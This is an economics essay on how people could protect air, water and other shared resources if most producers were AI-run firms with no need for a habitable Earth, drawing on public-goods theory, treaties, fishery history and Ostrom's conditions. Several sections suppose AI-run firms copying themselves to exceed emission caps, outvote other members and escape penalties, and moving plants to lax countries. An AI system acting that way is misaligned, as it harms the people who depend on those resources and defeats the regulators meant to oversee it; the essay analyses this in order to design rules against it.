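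Suppose 100 producers share an atmosphere. One unit of restraint, such as a tonne of a pollutant not released, costs a producer 10 and benefits every producer that needs a habitable Earth by 1. If all 100 need one, each unit brings a total benefit of 100, but the producer who supplies it gets back only 1, so nobody supplies any. If they agree to supply one unit each, every producer gains 100 at a cost of 10 and ends up 90 better off.

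Now suppose that 95 of them are AI-run firms that have no use for farmland or drinkable water. A unit of restraint still costs 10, but the producers' combined benefit from it is only 5. Even if all 100 cooperated perfectly, they would supply no restraint. An agreement among producers benefits them as a group only if more than ten of them need a habitable Earth.

This sum leaves out the benefit to people. A unit might be worth 1,000 to them, and Samuelson's rule would then call for far more restraint. But the firms will take that 1,000 into account only if people can pay or compel them. Even if the five other producers contributed everything they gain, people would have to add at least 5 per unit.

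Group size matters too. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group may succeed because one member gains enough to make paying for everything alone worthwhile. In the example, a producer would need enough farmland that each unit was worth more than 10 to it. Large groups usually need rewards or punishments for individual members, such as a benefit that only those who pay receive.

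Moving money between firms that already contribute may not raise the total. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) that if two firms give 30 and 20 to clean a lake, and a government moves 10 from the first firm to the second, the first will give 20 and the second 30, so the lake still gets 50. The total rises if the government instead taxes firms that were giving nothing, which in the example are the 95 AI-run firms.

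### When the weakest contributor decides

The discussion so far has assumed that every unit of restraint counts equally, which is roughly true for carbon dioxide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods work differently. If the landowners on a low island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, the sea comes in over the lowest one, so only the smallest contribution counts. For other goods only the largest counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and the best result is the one used.

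In theory, people should shirk least when the smallest contribution sets the protection everyone gets, because anyone who builds a low dyke floods their own land too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in the laboratory and found the most shirking when only the largest contribution counted. Large groups find it harder to keep contributions high. In a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people soon sank to the lowest possible contribution, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest.

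All of this assumes that every landowner wants to prevent the flood. A firm whose machines stand on stilts would build no dyke, and one such firm is enough to flood everybody. Some threats to habitability work the same way. For example, a single plant could ruin a region's water with a potent, long-lasting poison. Rules that bind 99 producers out of 100 give almost no protection against such threats. A carbon limit, by contrast, can tolerate a few outsiders as long as they stay small.

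The most hopeful case is when only the best effort matters. If one country or company invents a clean process that is cheaper than the dirty one, AI-run firms will adopt it to save money, whether or not they need clean air.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No court can reliably hold a country to a treaty, since a country can ignore the International Court of Justice. A treaty therefore has to enforce itself, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such a treaty can achieve very little when many countries share the resource.

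A worked example published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has ten identical countries. Treaty members choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

| Members | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
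| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Once a treaty has two members, a third country does equally well inside or outside it, so it may as well join. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three countries and achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

The 100 producers who all need a habitable Earth would do no better. Like the residents deciding whether to buy the filter, they would drop out until only 11 remained in the deal. If one more left, the remaining ten would only break even and have no reason to go on, so the deal would end. The 89 producers outside the deal would enjoy its results for free.

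If a unit of restraint cost 99.5 instead of 10, the treaty would need all 100 producers and would keep them, because it would collapse if anyone left. But each would gain only 0.5. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved more generally that a treaty can keep every country in only when the total gains are small. In a large group, abandoning cuts to punish one deserter would hurt the remaining members too much, so nobody believes the threat. A strong habit of keeping promises doesn't help much, because countries are free not to make them.

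Barrett warns against applying this to firms that can sign contracts, because a court can enforce those contracts. It fits AI-run firms only if no court can reach them, which would put them in much the same position as countries.

### Does a known danger make people cooperate?

The models above have no threshold. Manfred Milinski, a German biologist, and colleagues added one in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, and each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they risked losing all of it.

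| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | None of 10 |

A student who gave a fair share of €20 had €20 left to keep. When the risk was 90%, a student who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average, so reaching the target was clearly worthwhile, yet half of the groups missed it. When the risk was 10%, a student who gave nothing in a failed group would keep €36 on average, so failing made sense for the group. An AI-run firm that loses nothing when a region becomes uninhabitable has even less reason to contribute than the students in the 10% groups.

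In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. In groups of ten, each person could buy ten chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. The players could discuss targets and make non-binding pledges.

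When the threshold was known, it made sense to cooperate if others did. Someone who held back five expensive chips saved €5 and lost €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Each extra chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip cost €1, and its contributor gained €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05, while the group gained €2 in total.

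A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp dividing line between the two. With the numbers above, the line falls where the range is about 16 chips wide, since 15 / 0.95 ≈ 16. Behaviour in the laboratory changed around this line much as predicted. Even so, an uncertain threshold seems to be better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups cooperate more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists somewhere than when the damage is only gradual.

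Better science can therefore partly substitute for a treaty, and local thresholds are often precise enough for this. But every player in these experiments was a person who stood to lose money in the disaster. The results suggest that AI-run firms might cooperate to avoid a flood that would wreck their factories, but they give no reason to expect the firms to cooperate to protect a river that only people drink from.

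### How the Montreal Protocol got everyone in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Barrett notes that it included trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, which the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not. Members banned imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later of products that contained them. They also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it.

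The example of the 100 producers shows why limiting trade to members can persuade producers to join when a threat to stop cutting pollution fails. Suppose trade with another producer is worth 0.5 a year to each side, and members trade only with members. If 60 producers have joined, the next to join can trade with those 60 instead of the 39 other nonmembers. The extra trade is worth 10.5 a year, more than the 10 that restraint costs. If 50 have joined, joining would add only 0.5 in trade, so the producer stays out. The club therefore has to start large, which is one reason the Protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

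An AI-run firm that does not care about clean air would also join for the sake of the trade. But the 95 AI-run firms would not set up such a club or keep it going themselves, because together they would do better without the restraint and the trade ban. Someone who wants clean air therefore has to control enough of the trade to start the club and keep it going.

Other factors also helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. The United States, the largest economy, wanted the treaty because its government estimated at the time that cutting these chemicals would bring the country more than $1 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they were developing substitutes. Poorer countries got extra time, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

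A country's membership does not guarantee that all its producers obey. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Outsiders could detect the violations by sampling the air, but only the Chinese government could close the factories.

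### The shipping carbon price

Ships release about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 for a worldwide carbon price on shipping, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The 16 opponents were oil producers.

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the plan, which would have required ships to use fuel with lower emissions per unit of energy each year from 2028 to 2035. A ship that missed either of two targets would have had to buy "remedial units", at a higher price if it missed both. The money would have helped poorer countries clean up their shipping. Like China's early carbon permits, the plan did not cap total emissions, so they could still have grown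 if ships burned enough extra fuel.

The United States then threatened the plan's supporters with lost trade. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) lists the threats as restrictions on visas and port access, sanctions, penalties and port fees. When members met in October 2025 to adopt the plan, a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. Twenty-one members abstained. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* notes that they included Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, although most of the EU wanted to continue.

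The talks that ended in London on 4 December 2026 produced a three-page outline but no vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the United States made new threats, this time against the ships and cargo of countries that support the price. Negotiations resume in April 2027 with a new text. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would then have to comply from 2030.

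The outline is also weaker. It starts with one level of target instead of two, and leaves open when the second would return. Companies that missed the target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. As Carbon Brief points out, a firm could then profit from breaching the limit if its investment earned a return.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a split would make it harder to write and apply the detailed rules (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because the rules depend on cooperation between ports. But waiting for unity lets the most reluctant countries set the pace, and shipping companies are asking for certainty. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, said it was disappointed that the talks had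 ended without a final agreement.

Ports can still hold visiting ships to the standards of the IMO's main pollution treaty, even if the ships are registered in countries that never joined it. This advantage of shipping would matter with AI-run firms, which could register autonomous ships anywhere but would have to unload them at a port.

### Europe's border charge

Without waiting for a treaty, the EU has charged importers since January 2026 for the carbon dioxide released in making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, though they will not start buying certificates to cover the charge until 2027. The charge follows the price in the EU's own permit market and grows as European firms lose their free permits, so the proposal to keep free permits for longer would probably slow that growth.

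Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price is €75 a tonne, so the full charge is €150. If the steel comes from a country with a carbon price of €30, the EU deducts €60 and charges €90. That country's government could raise its own price to €75 and collect the whole €150 itself, which gives exporters' governments a good reason to price carbon too. Turkey, which sells heavily to Europe, passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market. Other countries, including India, object that the charge is unfair to poorer exporters.

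The charge covers only goods that enter Europe, so a country can easily avoid most of it without cutting emissions. For example, a country with one clean steelworks and nine dirty ones can send the clean steel to Europe and use the dirty steel at home.

| | Montreal Protocol | Shipping carbon price | EU border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | Lost trade with members | Little so far; supporters are the ones facing threats | A charge on goods sold to Europe |
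| Reward for joining | Money and extra time for poorer countries | A fund for poorer countries, now in doubt | A country can keep the revenue itself |
| Position of the largest economy | The United States pushed for it | The United States blocks it | The EU can act without American consent |
| State in late 2026 | Every country belongs | No agreed text | In force, with payments due from 2027 |

### Countries that compete for firms

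In one of Critch's stories, countries relax their rules to attract business and the stricter ones have to follow. Suppose two countries each host ten AI-run plants, and each plant pays $20 million a year in tax. The plants do no damage under strict rules, but under loose rules each one does $8 million of damage in each country, because the smoke crosses the border.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
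| Both strict | $200 million | $200 million |
| A loosens and all 20 plants move there | $240 million | −$160 million |
| Both loosen | $40 million | $40 million |

Country A gains by loosening its rules first. Country B then loosens its own to limit its losses, and both end up much worse off than before.

Among human firms, this race has been slower than many people feared. French manufacturers in the EU's carbon market, for example, don't seem to have moved their pollution abroad. Most firms need workers, suppliers and customers nearby, and moving a factory is expensive. An AI-run firm does not need local workers. If its capacity doubled every year, half of its plants would always be less than a year old, so it could shift most of its production within a couple of years by building its new plants elsewhere.

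Some of what people need to protect also lies inside single countries. The New Institute's *Planetary Commons* describes a proposal by 22 researchers to treat systems such as the Amazon rainforest and the Greenland ice sheet as commons that the whole world should care for, with duties for the states that contain them. This would help settle what each state owes the others. But a government that depended on revenue from AI-run firms in its forest would need a stronger reason than these duties to turn them away.

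In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries form a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff gives other countries a reason to join. In his model of 15 regions, no large group held together without tariffs. Tariffs of a few percent were enough to bring most regions in when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but even 10% was not enough when the price was $100. A club of major economies that wanted strict limits would therefore need harsher penalties, and its members would have to be willing to pay more for imports.

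The club's power to keep firms from moving to countries with loose rules depends on how much they sell to it. Suppose a plant sells $100 million of goods a year and would save $10 million in cleanup costs by moving to such a country. The club charges 15% on goods from that country. If the club buys 80% of the plant's output, the charge would be $12 million, so the plant stays. If the plant sells mostly to other AI-run firms outside the club, and the club buys only 5%, the charge would be $750,000, so the plant moves.

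In the production web, AI-run firms trade mostly with one another, so a border charge would have less effect as the web grew. The club might do better to threaten to cut off the firms' supplies. The most advanced chips depend on companies in a handful of places, including Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and a club that included those places could refuse to sell to firms in countries with loose rules. The threat would work until the firms could build their own chip factories.

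## Controlling the entry of new firms

Rules that bind every existing firm can still fail if new firms enter faster than regulators can deal with them. Economists have studied this problem mostly in fishing and hunting, where anyone with a boat or a rifle could take part.

### Why open access fills up

In the open-access fishery described earlier, boats kept arriving until the fleet's profit was gone. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributes this to the lack of an owner who could keep newcomers out. An owner could earn a rent from the fishing ground, as a landlord does from good farmland, and would limit the fleet to five boats, the most profitable number, to protect that rent.

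Gordon's model shows the state a fishery settles into but not how it gets there. Smith (1974), in *Economics of Production from Natural Resources*, an essay he first published in 1968, describes the change over time, using one model for fish, timber, oil and minerals. For a fishery, boats enter in proportion to the profit they can make and leave when they lose money, while the fish breed at their own pace. Bjørndal and Conrad (1987), in *The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery*, point out that boats often react a season late. Too many boats can then arrive while the stock is falling, and the fish can die out even though the model has a stable balance in which they survive.

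Giving one owner a whole stock of wild animals doesn't always prevent its extinction. Under Clark's 1973 condition, extinction is profitable when the last animals sell for more than they cost to catch and the owner can earn a return elsewhere clearly above the stock's fastest growth rate. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, adds that if a species dies out below some minimum number, an owner who starts with few enough animals makes the most money by killing them all, whatever the return elsewhere.

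### What happened when entry was fast

In 1865 between 10 and 15 million bison lived on the Great Plains. Around 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather, and hunters killed nearly all the animals in little more than ten years. By the late 1880s fewer than 100 remained wild there. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, blames the new process, free entry into hunting and a steady price for hides. Bison hides barely affected the price because they made up only 3–4% of the world's hide exports, even in the peak year of 1875.

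Hunting bison required little more than a rifle, a knife and a wagon. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, estimate that a crew of four could collect 1,500 hides a month, worth about $4,500, when a ranch worker earned $50. Taylor estimates that a herd of 7.5 million could have supported a kill of 750,000 a year, but exports alone passed a million hides in 1875. The southern herd was gone by 1879. The northern herd lasted about four years longer, probably because the Sioux kept hunters out until the US Army defeated them.

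Congress was already discussing a bill to restrict bison hunting in 1866, and in 1874 both houses passed one that would have let only Native hunters kill female bison on federal land. President Grant let it lapse unsigned. His interior secretary thought that losing the bison would push Native people into farming. Congress did not give real protection to the last wild herd, in Yellowstone, until 1894. Hunters scattered across the plains would have been hard to police, but Taylor notes that a tax on hides at the ports could have worked, because most hides were exported.

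When Japan's own sea urchins ran out in the mid-1970s, its importers turned to Korea, then to the Pacific coast of the Americas, and reached Maine in 1987. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that Maine's harvest rose from about 640 tonnes that year to about 19,000 tonnes in 1993. The state first required a special permit in 1992 and stopped issuing new licences in 1994, when nearly 3,000 people already had one. By 2009 the harvest had fallen to about 660 tonnes.

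Maine's freeze came a year after the peak and left a huge number of harvesters in place. The state also never limited the total catch. Johnson and colleagues think the rules covered too large an area. Urchins live on separate underwater ledges, and any licence holder could strip any ledge in the zone, so each ledge was still open access. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, warn that harvesters can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. In a passage quoted in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), they conclude that restraints must exist before the resource is at risk.

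The United States limited the hunting of North Pacific fur seals early, but only on land. After it bought Alaska in 1867, unauthorised hunters took more than 200,000 skins in two years from the Pribilof Islands, where the seals breed. The government then leased the islands to a single company with a quota of 100,000 skins a year, as American Heritage's *Seals Are About Gone* recounts. Anyone could still hunt at sea, where a fleet of about 300 boats killed up to 75,000 seals a year, most of them pregnant females, according to What Is Missing?'s *Northern fur seals timeline*. By American estimates, the number of breeding females fell from 600,000 in 1880 to 150,000 in 1896, though Britain, whose subjects owned many of the boats, attributed the decline to other causes.

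The economist James Wilen tested Smith's theory on this fleet in a 1976 paper, which a journal reprinted as *Common Property Resources and the Dynamics of Overexploitation* (2018). In his results, the seals began to recover after the fleet had grown too large, unlike the North Sea herring that Bjørndal and Conrad studied. But by 1910 the herd was badly depleted and hunting at sea had almost stopped. The United States, Britain, Japan and Russia agreed to ban hunting at sea in 1911, 43 years after it began. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* describes how Congress then stopped all sealing for five years and the herd grew back.

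### Limits that came in time

North Sea herring came closer to dying out. Herring swim in schools, so boats with fish-finding equipment can catch them even when few are left. Bjørndal and Conrad's estimates imply that halving the stock cut each Norwegian boat's catch by only about a third, and boats did not leave fast enough for the fish to recover. Norway and the European Economic Community closed the fishery at the end of 1977. In a simulation with no closure and a higher price, the herring died out in 1983. The actual stock that year was about 600,000 tonnes, still below the 1.0 to 1.4 million that Bjørndal and Conrad estimated to be best.

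In 1963, while rock lobster catches were still good, Western Australia stopped issuing new licences for the fishery and limited the number of pots. The fishery stayed productive for decades, and in 2000 it became the first fishery the Marine Stewardship Council certified as sustainable. But fishers got better at finding lobsters, so the state later cut the number of pots and eventually capped the total catch. Limiting the number of firms controls the total harm only if the harm each firm does stays about the same.

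### How little time a fast rush leaves

Suppose each firm removes 0.5% of a stock every year, and the stock can renew itself by at most 30% a year. Taylor and Weder show that a stock must die out if people keep taking a larger share of it each year than its highest growth rate, so the limit here is 60 firms. Ten firms that double in number every year reach that limit after

ln(60 / 10) / ln(2) ≈ 2.6 years

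If a rule takes five years to come into force, 320 firms will by then be removing the stock at a rate of 160% a year. The table assumes that the stock starts at its full size and grows more slowly the closer it is to that size.

| Year | Firms | Rate of removal, per year | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 94% |
| 2 | 40 | 20% | 84% |
| 3 | 80 | 40% | 68% |
| 4 | 160 | 80% | 43% |
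| 5 | 320 | 160% | 17% |
| 6 | 640 | 320% | 2% |

After three years there are already too many firms, but two-thirds of the stock remains, so an official who measured only the stock would see little cause for alarm. Regulators therefore also need to count firms and track how fast their number grows. In year five, cutting the number of firms to 60 would no longer be enough, because the stock would renew by 25% a year while the firms took 30%. Many species also die out once their numbers fall below a minimum, even if all hunting stops.

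A cap of 60 firms is too high because it lets the stock shrink towards zero. With 30 firms, the stock would settle at half its full size, where it yields the most. Starting from ten, the number of firms passes 30 after only 1.6 years.

One answer to slow rules is to start with a ban. Weder and Taylor suggest this for the treaty that restricts trade in endangered species. Under their proposal, described in the University of Basel's *Dangerous demand*, protection would be automatic, and member countries would have to vote to remove it. A government could likewise close a river to new plants until it has measured how much waste the river can take. Delay would then hold up new plants instead of harming the river. The ban would also block some harmless plants, and firms would lobby hard for exemptions.

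### Firms that can be copied

A new AI-run firm may need little more than a copy of an existing firm's software and a company registration. Because copying is cheap, several common kinds of rule don't work.

Suppose a river can safely take 100 tonnes of waste a year, and a regulator allows each of ten firms 10 tonnes. A firm that wants to release 50 tonnes registers four copies of itself. The river now receives 140 tonnes, even though every firm is obeying the law. Exemptions for small firms have the same flaw, because a large firm can split itself until every piece is exempt.

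Free permits for newcomers also make it profitable for firms to copy themselves. If each new firm received 1,000 permits worth $75 each, and registering cost $500, every copy would earn $74,500. When the permits come from a fixed reserve, copying can't raise total pollution, but one owner could take all the permits meant for newcomers. If the regulator issues extra permits for each new firm, total pollution also rises. The EU avoids this by reserving some permits for new plants and basing each plant's share on what it produces, so a copy without a factory gets nothing.

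A firm can also outvote the others by copying itself. In a group of ten firms with one vote each, a firm that made nine copies of itself would control ten of the nineteen votes. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network can't in practice rule it out unless a trusted authority vouches for each member's identity.

A fixed cap on total emissions doesn't reward a firm for copying itself. If the regulator sells 100 one-tonne permits for the river, a thousand copies of a firm still can't legally release more than 100 tonnes between them. The waste-heat limit would work the same way, because it caps total terawatts. A tax on each tonne doesn't reward copying either, since ten small firms pay as much as one large firm with the same total emissions. But the tax doesn't stop total emissions from rising as more firms arrive.

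### Licences, registers and charges

Ostrom's conditions for lasting commons include clear boundaries around who may use the resource, which governments usually draw by issuing licences. Licences for AI-run firms should be attached to things that software cannot copy, such as a furnace or a water intake. Each licence should also limit how much the plant may release, or its owner will enlarge the plant, much as Australian boats got better at finding lobsters. The agency has to decide how many licences to issue before firms rush to enter, and it must be able to shut down any firm that operates without one.

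A register of identities would let a regulator treat a firm and its copies as one. It needs a trusted body to run it and something scarce to tie each firm to, such as a person, a plant or a deposit. A person is the weakest of these, because firms can pay people to lend their names. Paying $100 for a name would be well worth it if each copy brings in $74,500 of permits. The register should also record which AI system runs each firm, because firms with different owners might still act as one if the same system made all their decisions.

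An entry charge makes newcomers pay for the losses they cause other firms. In the fishery, where the sixth boat gains four tonnes a week at the others' expense, a weekly charge worth 4.5 tonnes of fish would keep it away and leave the first five with a small profit. But if the price of fish doubled and the charge stayed the same in money, the number of boats would rise to eight. The regulator therefore has to know roughly what a newcomer would gain and revise the charge as that changes. A flat charge per firm would also favour one giant firm over ten small ones that do the same damage, so the charge should depend on plant capacity.

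### What still slows physical entry

A copied firm needs factories, energy and land before it can do much physical damage. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, estimate that once AI can do all the thinking and robots all the manual work, robot factories using current physical technology could build copies of themselves about once a year. They expect the pace to increase later. Their most extreme case, tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks, depends on technology that nobody has built.

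Yearly doubling would be very fast, but it is hard to rule out. China raised its steel output from about 220 million tonnes in 2003 to about 420 million in 2006, using human workers. But that was a single industry, and it could buy ore and machinery from the rest of the world. If all of industry doubled every year, mines, power stations and ports would have to expand at a similar pace. New mines often take more than a decade to open, and large plants can wait years for a connection to the electricity grid.

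These delays give regulators more time to act. If the ten firms in the example were physical plants that doubled in number every three years, a rule that took five years would come into force when there were 32 of them instead of 320.

Firms can avoid some of the delays by buying existing factories and running them harder. A steelworks running at 70% of capacity can raise its output by more than 40% without any construction. Small mobile machines also make entry harder to control, because a factory that had already built a million fishing or logging robots could send them anywhere within weeks.

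The slow steps also let officials block a plant before it exists by refusing a water intake, a change of land use or a grid connection. A government that can't afford to lose the taxes from existing AI-run plants can still turn away the next one, because its budget doesn't yet depend on that plant. To do so, it must control something the firm can't do without. A grid connection may not be enough, since a firm in a hurry may generate its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

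## Letting firms govern a shared resource themselves: Ostrom's conditions

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets all the milk from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass. He thought the solution was either private ownership or government control. Elinor Ostrom collected cases of users who had instead protected a shared resource by making and enforcing their own rules. This requires less from a government than a tax or a cap does, which matters if governments have lost much of their power over AI-run firms. But it works only if the users want the resource to last.

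### Why some shared resources last

For *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom studied lasting systems such as pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation in Spain and the Philippines. Acheson (2011) notes that she also studied failures, including fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls spending weeks looking for specific rules that the successes shared and finding none. She then looked for more general regularities and found eight conditions that separated the lasting systems from the failures.

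Her first case was Törbel, a Swiss village whose cows spend the summer on a shared pasture more than 2,000 metres up. *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (Netting, 1976) traced its rules through the village archive. In February 1483, 22 residents signed an agreement to regulate the pasture, the forest and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to graze animals on the pasture or fell timber. A rule of 1517 allowed each villager to send up only as many cows as he could feed through the winter, with heavy fines for sending more, and the village still enforced it when Netting wrote.

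A family whose meadows grew enough hay for four cows could send four to the pasture. Splitting into two households would not have let it send more, because the hay would have stayed the same. Nobody had to measure the grass, but the rule protects the pasture only if the village's hay feeds no more cows than the pasture can, which seems to have been true for centuries. Checking was also easy, because owners visited their cows on Sundays and poor grazing soon showed up as less milk and cheese.

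Families in the village owned their hay meadows, gardens and grain fields, which gave reliable harvests and rewarded extra work. They shared land that produced little per hectare and was useful only in large pieces.

In Alanya, Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and moved one spot along each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Ostrom's chapter *Analyzing institutional failures and fragilities* contrasts them with fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, who never established effective rules. Those two fisheries became badly overcrowded and their profits disappeared, much as in the open-access fishery with ten boats. In Sri Lanka, fishers had a clever system for taking turns but could not enforce a rule to keep extra nets out.

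Economic theory had predicted that nobody would make or enforce such rules, because each user would leave the work to the others. Ostrom found that some users do both. They follow rules that limit their own gains as long as they believe most others do, watch one another, and punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Basurto and Ostrom 2009) accepts that Hardin is often right where users are anonymous, distrust one another, cannot communicate and have no rules. AI-run firms could communicate easily, but they might well be anonymous, and a firm run only for profit fits the old theory better than a villager does.

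### Testing the list

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies relevant to Ostrom's conditions and rated each study's support for them from one to five. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33; much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork.

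They also drew 77 cases from the studies and recorded which conditions each community met and whether it had managed its resource well over the long term.

| Condition | Successes where communities met it | Successes where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear list of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
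| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say for those affected | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom to make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested levels of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

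Every condition is associated with success, though the link for nested levels is weak and might be due to chance. The numbers are small, because many case studies did not mention every condition, and cannot prove that the conditions cause success. One study of 95 Indian forests found more guards where the forest was in worse shape, apparently because villagers hired guards once they saw the damage.

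Cox and colleagues split three of the conditions in two. They separated the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, the fit with local circumstances from the balance between what users contribute and what they receive, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. They accepted the criticism that the list omits factors such as group size and how much members depend on the resource. All of the cases concerned communities of people, mostly farmers, fishers and forest users.

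### The eight conditions among AI-run firms

Clear boundaries assure each user that outsiders will not take what the users leave. AI-run firms could agree on a list of members in seconds, but copies of firms would make the list useless unless each member's share depended on something software cannot copy. In Törbel, for example, the number of cows a family could graze depended on its hay. Boundaries can also hurt the people they exclude. The 1483 agreement protected the grass partly by keeping outsiders off it, and an association of firms along a river could similarly treat a village that draws water as a trespasser.

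Rules that fit the place are fairer and easier to obey. In the farmer-run irrigation systems of Taos, New Mexico, members receive water in proportion to their land in good years, and their land also determines how much maintenance work they owe. In a drought, the rule changes so that every member has enough to survive. AI-run firms could recalculate shares like these every hour using river gauge readings. But the drought rule protects only members, and if a chip factory were a member, the rule would have to guarantee it enough water to keep its machines running.

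Giving affected people a say in the rules lets those who know the place change them when conditions change. Formal membership is not enough. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, every resident belonged to the assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective. AI-run firms could vote every minute at almost no cost, but the outcome would mean little if one owner controlled most of the voters. The condition also protects people only if they are counted among those affected.

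Monitoring matters most when the monitors answer to the users. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, local households paid two guards out of their own contributions and supervised them. In the Dhulikhel forest, also in Nepal, the municipality paid the guards and banned all harvesting, although villagers had always gathered fallen twigs and leaf litter. Few people obeyed the ban, and the forest came under heavy pressure. AI-run firms could probably monitor one another better than villagers can, with sensors on every chimney and pipe. But they would measure only what worries them. A group that feared dust in its chip factories would buy dust sensors but not arsenic sensors.

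Graduated penalties start small. This puzzled Ostrom, because in the economics of crime a penalty should exceed the expected gain from cheating. She concluded that the first fine is mainly a way to let offenders know that others noticed and still trust them to do better, which suits people who break rules by mistake.

Penalties that start small and rise with each offence suit profit-maximising firms less well. Suppose breaking a rule earns a firm 10 each time. The first fine is 1, the second is 5, and the third offence leads to expulsion, which costs the firm 200. Even if the group catches every offence, a firm that cares only about profit will break the rule twice, make 14 after fines, and then obey. If it can register a new copy of itself for each offence, it will pay only 1 each time and never stop. A group of AI-run firms would therefore need higher first fines and a reliable record of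 who owns each firm.

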